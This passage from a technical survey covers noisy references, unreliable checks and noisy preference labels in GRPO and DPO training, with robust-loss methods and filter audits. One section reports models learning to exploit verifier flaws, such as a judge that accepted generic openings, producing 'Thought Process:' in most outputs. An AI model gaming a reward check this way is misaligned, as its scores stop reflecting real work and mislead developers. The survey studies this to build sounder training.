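GRPO amplifies such accidents. If the model truly solves a problem 1 percent of the time and guesses the right answer another 4 percent, four out of five rewards go to guesses. GRPO gives a lone pass among eight answers an advantage of 2.65. A rare pass on a difficult problem may therefore be the most useful answer in the batch or a lucky guess. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives rare passes even more weight, which would reinforce both real solutions and lucky guesses.

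The two experiments define "hardest" differently, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Pikus and colleagues use the term for a fixed tenth of the prompts, on tasks that their models could often learn to solve. In the other experiment, it covers every problem with no pass in eight attempts, including many that the models could hardly ever solve. Both results support training on difficult prompts that the model solves occasionally, but neither shows that prompts it never solves are useful.

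### Wrong references that a model can and cannot produce

In image classification, every wrong label affects the loss, but in GRPO, a wrong reference answer affects the reward part of the gradient only if the model sometimes produces that answer. Yang and colleagues call a wrong reference active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't.

If the reference is inactive, all the answers fail, so the advantages are zero and the problem only wastes computation. If it is active, wrong answers that match it receive a positive advantage, and any correct answers receive a negative one.

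Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong references. For inactive errors, they used text that the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers that the model had just produced. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, on which the untrained model scored 24.8 percent:

| Wrong references | Inactive | Active |
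|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Active errors were worse than inactive errors at every level, but the difference was large only at 10 and 90 percent. Even with 90 percent inactive errors, which left just 80 usable problems, the model gained more than 11 points over its starting score.

Dynamic sampling and pass-rate filters can therefore remove inactive errors, but they tend to keep active errors, which are more harmful, because those produce groups with mixed results.

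### The small-loss criterion in GRPO

Yang and colleagues also tested small-loss selection directly. With half of the references wrong, average accuracy on the six tests was:

| Method | Inactive errors | Active errors |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on all the data | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| Small-loss selection | 36.6% | 18.1% |
| Random selection | 38.0% | 34.8% |
| Replacement by stable majority answers | 44.9% | 41.9% |

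With active errors, the model trained using small-loss selection performed worse than it had before training, and far worse than the one trained using random selection. Yang and colleagues explain that in GRPO, a small loss often means that every answer in a group passed or every answer failed. Small-loss selection therefore keeps groups that contribute no gradient.

The pass rate is a closer counterpart of the small loss in image classification than the GRPO loss is, because it measures how often the model's answer agrees with the reference. The GRPO loss does not measure how well a model's predictions fit a label. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so at the first update after sampling, the reward part of the standard GRPO loss is zero whatever the rewards.

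Early learning has a counterpart in this setting. With half of the references wrong, the majority answer was truly correct on more than 60 percent of problems early in training, whether their references were correct or wrong. Training on the correctly labelled problems evidently helped with the others. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong references fell behind accuracy on the rest. The replacement method builds on this pattern by using the answers that emerge early to correct the references.

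However, a high pass rate can be a sign of a wrong reference. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on references that were wrong answers from that same model. Its average training reward was 149 percent higher than with correct references, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. A filter that favoured high pass rates could select these wrong references over correct ones on difficult problems.

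### Random and exploitable errors in the check

A check can be unreliable even when the reference is right. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that it accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If these errors are random, the average reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct one. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the direction of learning depends only on J, the probability that a correct answer is rewarded minus the probability that a wrong one is. If both error rates are 20 percent, J is 0.6 and correct answers still have the advantage on average. If both are 50 percent, J is zero and the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

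Some models behave nearly as this theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 after training with the rewards for 40 percent of questions reversed, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

How errors are distributed within groups also matters. Plesner and colleagues, also in that survey, found that reversing the rewards of up to 15 percent of whole groups reduced the best validation reward by less than 2 points, while reversing 10 percent of individual rewards reduced it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

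A likely reason is that reversing a whole group of failures turns it into a group of passes, which still has no gradient. Individual errors make the rewards unequal, which creates one. If eight answers are all wrong and each reward has a 10 percent chance of reversal, the rewards stay equal only 43 percent of the time. In the other 57 percent of cases, the gradient comes entirely from errors. Dynamic sampling would keep those groups and drop the ones with no reward errors.

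Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy on their arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when the check was correct. In another experiment in the survey, a language model judge tended to accept answers with a generic opening, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". A filter that selects answers for their high rewards keeps such answers. Dynamic sampling drops them only once every answer in the group uses the trick, after the model has already learned it.

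False acceptances don't always lead to this. Zhang and colleagues (not the Policy Filtration team) trained a model with programming tests that accepted some wrong solutions. Training reward was 8.4 points higher than it should have been, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The model apparently found no general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

### Why experiments disagree about wrong references

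In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much with wrong references as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those supposedly wrong references and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognised an equivalent answer. They then screened the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a language model judge, and excluded 16.4 percent of it. The screening aimed to remove every correct reference, so some of the excluded ones may really have been wrong.

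Trained with the remaining 12,769 wrong references, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct references, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The average drop over these tests grew from about 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong references to 9.8 points with 100 percent.

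Zhu and Kang also tested five modified versions of GRPO with half of the references wrong, including DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, and a method that corrects for known error rates. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct references. Dynamic sampling's failure is expected from the distinction between active and inactive errors, because the model itself produced these wrong references.

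Rahman and colleagues appear more optimistic. When they replaced up to 30 percent of the references with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, accuracy stayed close to that of training on correct references. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved when 70 percent of the references were wrong. But improving on the starting model is a weaker standard than matching a model trained on correct references, so these results are compatible with the losses that Zhu and Kang measured.

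The effect of wrong references also depends on the model. Llama models did clearly worse on mathematics and science once half of the references were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong references. It evidently learned wrong answers as easily as right ones, whereas early-learning methods depend on right answers being easier to learn.

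Contaminated tests can hide the harm done by bad rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8 percent. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the test problems during its original training. Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, which came out after the model, and Llama models gained little or got worse.

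*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with random or wrong rewards makes the Qwen model retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the model's starting score depends heavily on the format of the prompt, so part of an apparent gain may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the effect of random rewards depended on the stage of a model's original training, and only some runs started from the middle of that training reached high accuracy. Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unsettled. Whatever the cause, a rising score on an old test does not show that the rewards were correct or that a filter removed the wrong ones.

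Zhu and Kang's test with real human errors is less open to these objections. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them by hand. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original data than on the corrected version. The method that corrects for known error rates did not reliably help here either.

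## Alternatives to discarding, and how to test a filter

A filter either keeps a preference pair or drops it. Other methods keep every pair and change the loss so that doubtful labels have less influence on the model. Most of these methods need an estimate of how often labels are wrong, either one rate for the whole dataset or a separate rate for each pair.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every pair has the same probability ε, below one half, of carrying a swapped label. Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary loss on a pair with margin m. With the label swapped, the loss would be ℓ(−m). Robust DPO combines the two:

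robust loss = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtracted term cancels the effect of the swapped labels on average. To see why, let m be the margin in favour of the truly better response. With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m). With probability ε the label is wrong, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m). The average of the numerator is

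[(1 − ε)² − ε²] · ℓ(m) + [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)] · ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(m)

Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(m), the loss on the correct label, so the robust loss is unbiased.

This works only if ε is the right rate for the pair. If the pair's own error rate is ρ, the average loss is

[(1 − ρ − ε) · ℓ(m) + (ρ − ε) · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose errors average 20 percent over the dataset but vary between pairs, and the developer sets ε to 0.2:

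| Pair's error rate | Average loss | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25 · ℓ(m) − 0.25 · ℓ(−m) | None, as the loss falls without limit |
| 20% | ℓ(m) | None, but the loss levels off at zero |
| 40% | 0.67 · ℓ(m) + 0.33 · ℓ(−m) | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.33 · ℓ(m) + 0.67 · ℓ(−m) | −0.69 |

The loss overcorrects on pairs that annotators rarely get wrong and undercorrects on the difficult ones. On pairs that most annotators get wrong, the model still learns the wrong answer.

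In an idealised model, Chowdhury and colleagues show that even with the correct noise rate ε, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20 percent noise and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

The first test of robust DPO used data that fit its assumption of random label flips. A GPT-2 model completed film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and 40 percent of the labels were swapped at random. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, as high as DPO with clean labels, while DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, where the true flip rate is unknown, 0.1 worked best of the four values tried for ε, the assumed rate. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for DPO.

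Robust DPO probably does not deal with everything that is wrong in real data, since it still benefited from majority-vote removal in PrefCleanBench.

### Label smoothing and soft labels

Label smoothing adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m)

Label smoothing applied to DPO is known as conservative DPO. With a smoothing rate ε of 0.2, the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39 and rises again at larger margins. This limits how far any single label can push the margin, which limits memorisation.

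Smoothing weakens the learned preference and does not correct the noise. If 20 percent of labels are wrong, ordinary training gives the better response a probability of 0.80, while smoothing with ε at 0.2 gives it 0.68. The better response still ranks first, but by a smaller margin. In the film review test, smoothing scored 0.83, below ordinary DPO.

Soft labels give each pair its own target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged each pair's margin over them. They call this average, μ, the preference strength. The final reward model then learns to give the chosen response a probability of σ(μ):

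loss = σ(μ) · ℓ(m) + (1 − σ(μ)) · ℓ(−m)

A strength of 3 gives a target of 0.95 and a strength of 0 gives 0.5. A strength of −2 gives 0.12, so the model learns to prefer the rejected response. In one pair with a strength of −5.86, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen reply is "That's a tough one", while the rejected reply gives several pieces of advice. About a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a negative strength.

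Wang and colleagues checked the score by sorting the validation set by strength into groups of 500 pairs and having GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16 percent of pairs in the lowest group, 54 percent in the group nearest zero and 96 percent in the highest group. So most labels in the lowest group look wrong, but GPT-4 agreed with 82 of the 500, and soft labels would reverse those too. Soft labels are therefore riskier than discarding for hard but correctly labeled pairs, because if all ten models misjudge such a pair, the final model learns the wrong answer from it.

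Wang and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts and 100 helpfulness prompts to compare language models trained with soft labels and with ordinary RLHF. On the harmful prompts, the soft-label models won 69 comparisons and lost 7. On the helpfulness prompts they won 24 and lost 16, a difference that could be due to chance. On Arena-Hard they won 55.3 percent, but their answers averaged 386 tokens, against 338 for the ordinary RLHF models, so length may explain part of that gain.

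### A flip probability for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate error rate for each pair. It assumes that the annotator first forms a true preference, and that something external, such as a distraction, then swaps the label with probability ε_x. If the language model being trained assigns probability p to the observed label being the true preference, the probability of observing that label is (1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p). The paper's method, FA-DPO, minimises the negative logarithm of this probability.

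A logistic regression predicts ε_x from the lengths of the two responses, their log probabilities and their DPO scores. It uses only the average and absolute difference of each feature across the two responses, so the estimate does not depend on which response the annotator chose. After a warm-up, training alternates between the regression and the language model.

The next table shows how strongly each method pushes the margin up on a single pair, using an error rate of 0.2 for methods that need one. A negative number means the method pushes the margin down.

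| Method | Margin 4 | Margin 0 | Margin −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Robust DPO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| Label smoothing | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| FA-DPO | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

FA-DPO keeps every pair, but it hardly trains on a label that strongly contradicts the model. A hard but correctly labeled pair with a margin of −4 loses about 95 percent of its influence. Robust DPO and label smoothing still learn from such a pair. FA-DPO does not train on the pair at all when ε_x is 0.5, and it reverses the update when ε_x is higher.

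Noisy labels alone are not enough to determine the error rate, because an 80 to 20 split can come from differences in taste, random errors or both. Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO learns the right preferences given the right flip probabilities, and the right flip probabilities given the right preferences. Neither result guarantees that learning both together from noisy labels will get both right.

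Their main experiments used artificial errors that a logistic model had placed according to features of each pair. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback:

| Method | Accuracy, 20% swapped | Win rate, 20% swapped | Accuracy, 40% swapped | Win rate, 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.9% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 56.1% |
| Label smoothing | 75.2% | 64.5% | 65.7% | 56.1% |
| Robust DPO | 74.0% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 55.9% |
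| FA-DPO | 78.8% | 65.1% | 78.9% | 68.5% |

With 40 percent of labels swapped, the two methods that use a single rate did no better or barely better than DPO. FA-DPO lost no accuracy when the share of swapped labels rose from 20 to 40 percent, but the test suited it because a model of the same type had generated the errors. On the original UltraFeedback labels, with the much smaller Pythia-1B, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2 to 73.1 percent and left the win rate unchanged at about 67 percent. The test set excluded pairs with a rating gap of 0.5 or less, so these accuracies do not cover close pairs.

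### A small trusted set

Trusted labels can supply the missing information about error rates. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use them to reward single responses as good or bad. Each response has two error rates: μ(x), the probability that a good response gets a bad label, and ν(x), the probability that a bad response gets a good one. The method works as follows:

1. A small network predicts both rates for every response.
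2. The method converts each noisy label r, which is 0 or 1, into an estimate of the true label, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
3. Optimal transport matches these estimates to trusted labels on similar responses, and the network adjusts its rates to lower the cost of the match.
4. The reward model trains with a loss corrected for the two rates. If both rates equal ε for every response, this is the robust loss given earlier.

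The corrected loss is unbiased if the estimated rates are right and μ + ν is below 1 for every response. The trusted labels must also cover the kinds of response on which errors occur. If a rare kind has no trusted examples nearby, its estimated rates come from responses that may not resemble it, so its hard but correct labels have little protection.

In the experiments, 5 percent of the training labels were trusted and the rest had artificial errors whose probability varied by response. The table gives R² on clean test labels. TrainRef is the strongest earlier method that also uses trusted labels.

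| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| Corrected loss with one global rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the rate vary accounts for most of the gain over using one global rate. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of more trusted labels levelled off at about 60 percent of the trusted set, or 3 percent of the training data. Reward models trained with CleanRM on PKU-SafeRLHF also led to safer language models. Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench was 0.794 with CleanRM, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 with ordinary reward modelling.

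Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work. Their trusted labels came from the same source as the noisy ones. If a developer got trusted labels from experts instead, any difference in taste between the experts and the annotators would count as noise.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) keeps every pair without estimating a flip rate. Its reward model describes each response by factors with uncertain strengths, and a penalty favours using few of them. This design is meant to suppress superficial cues such as length. But if most labels favour longer responses, the penalty alone is unlikely to remove that cue.

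### Minority preferences under each method

Return to the example in which 80 percent of people prefer a short answer, 20 percent prefer a long one and nobody makes a mistake. Each loss pushes the model towards a different probability for the short answer:

| Method | Short answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% |
| Dropping the fifth of pairs with the highest loss | 100% |
| Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 | 100% |
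| FA-DPO with an estimated flip probability of 0.2 | 100% |
| Label smoothing with ε = 0.2 | 68% |
| Soft labels | 80% |

Robust DPO keeps the minority's labels in the dataset but treats them as errors to cancel, which has the same effect as deleting them. Soft labels preserve the split between majority and minority if the ten reward models learned the proportions and did not memorise individual labels, but soft labels do not record who held which view.

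CleanRM's result depends on who supplies the trusted labels. If those labels also split 80 to 20, the method has no noise to correct. If they are majority votes, the method treats the minority's labels as errors. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two reasonable replies, one practical and one consoling, and treat the practical one as the true preference.

### Auditing the discarded pairs

An average win rate cannot show which correct labels a filter removed. A developer can estimate this by relabelling samples:

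1. Record which pairs the filter keeps and drops, along with the type of prompt and, if known, the annotator's group.
2. Draw a random sample of dropped pairs and another of kept pairs within each type and group.
3. Mix the samples and shuffle the order of the responses. Hide the original label, the score and the filter's decision from the relabellers, and let them answer "equal" or "both bad".
4. Estimate the number of correct labels among the kept and the dropped pairs, and calculate coverage for each group.

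Suppose relabellers uphold 90 of 200 dropped labels. The share of correct labels among the dropped pairs is then 45 percent, and the margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.45 · 0.55 / 200), or about 7 points. If the filter dropped 20,000 pairs, it discarded between 7,600 and 10,400 correct labels. A sample of kept pairs completes the calculation:

| Prompts | Kept pairs | Labels upheld | Dropped pairs | Labels upheld | Coverage |
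|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80,000 | 90% | 20,000 | 45% | 89% |
| One rare type | 1,000 | 95% | 1,000 | 70% | 58% |

Dropping 20,000 pairs at random would give 80 percent coverage, so the filter does better than chance overall and much worse on the rare type. A simple random sample of 200 dropped pairs would contain only about 10 of that type, too few to reveal the problem. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) audits CIFAR-10N using a finer division into 40 groups, defined by the given label and how far two other annotations agree with it. A similar audit could divide preference data by prompt type and agreement.

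The kept pairs also need checking because a filter can miss systematic errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 document images in which unclear category boundaries produced frequent, systematic errors. Models trained on those labels were confident in the wrong ones, so confident learning could not establish the error rate, and the audit used human review instead.

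Relabellers' mistakes distort the measured share of correct labels more among kept pairs than among dropped ones. If relabellers err at random on 10 percent of pairs, a measured 45 percent among dropped pairs corresponds to a true share of 44 percent, but a measured 90 percent among kept pairs corresponds to 100 percent. Having several people judge some pairs independently helps to estimate the relabellers' error rate.

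Relabellers also need time and tools. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. When annotators also had written guidelines, search engines and help with running code, their labels raised it by 3.2 points.

A language model can relabel more pairs, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs may not hold on the dropped ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audits image benchmarks built from pictures that models get wrong, and it first checks its model judges against two sets of human labels on such pictures. The pairs a filter drops are selected in a similar way, so a model that relabels them needs the same check.

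### Comparing the trained models

After the audit has measured what the filter removed, a training experiment can measure whether removing it helped. The experiment should compare the model trained on the filtered data with a baseline trained after dropping the same number of pairs at random. A second baseline should drop as many pairs at random from each prompt type as the filter did, because a filter can improve a model just by changing the mix of prompts. All the models should train for the same number of steps, with several runs each.

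The evaluation needs to report separate results for difficult and rare prompts, and these prompts should be chosen before filtering. The judge should not have been used in the filtering, and should preferably have been trained on different labels, because judges often make the same mistakes. Where reference answers or tests exist, they are better than a judge.

Published studies already make several of these checks. Qi and colleagues compared their selection with a random tenth of the data and reported results for difficult chat and reasoning separately. Gao and colleagues tested their filtered models on mathematics problems with reference answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the pairs their filter dropped. Ma and colleagues measured coverage of each class in medical images, but none of the preference studies discussed here reports coverage by prompt type or annotator group.

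*Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closest to a full audit, because people judged random samples of both kept and reversed labels. The results given earlier were for older public reward models used as the filter. The developers' own models did far better:

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older public models | 71% | 60% |
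| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained only on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| The last two together | 86% | 92% |

The last row shows the filter the developers adopted. If its rates held for all 26 million kept and 14 million discarded pairs, the filter removed about 1.1 million correct labels and its coverage was 95 percent. The paper gives neither the sample sizes nor a breakdown by prompt type. The developers caution that not all discarded pairs are incorrect or useless, and say they lacked the budget to verify that pool further.

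### When relabellers disagree

Relabelling measures the number of mistakes only where a right answer exists. In the 80 to 20 example, no annotator made a mistake, so a filter that drops every minority label corrects nothing. Randomly chosen relabellers would still uphold only 20 percent of the dropped labels, so the audit would make the filter look accurate.

Relabellers from the original annotator's group would uphold nearly all of those labels, and asking the original annotator again would show whether the preference is stable. A large gap between the two results would show that the filter is removing a point of view. The audit cannot determine which group's preference the model should follow.

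Pairs that relabellers judge equal should be counted separately, because counting them as label errors would overstate the filter's accuracy and counting them as correct labels would understate it. The audit needs a fact-checker or a reference answer to catch biases that everyone shares.
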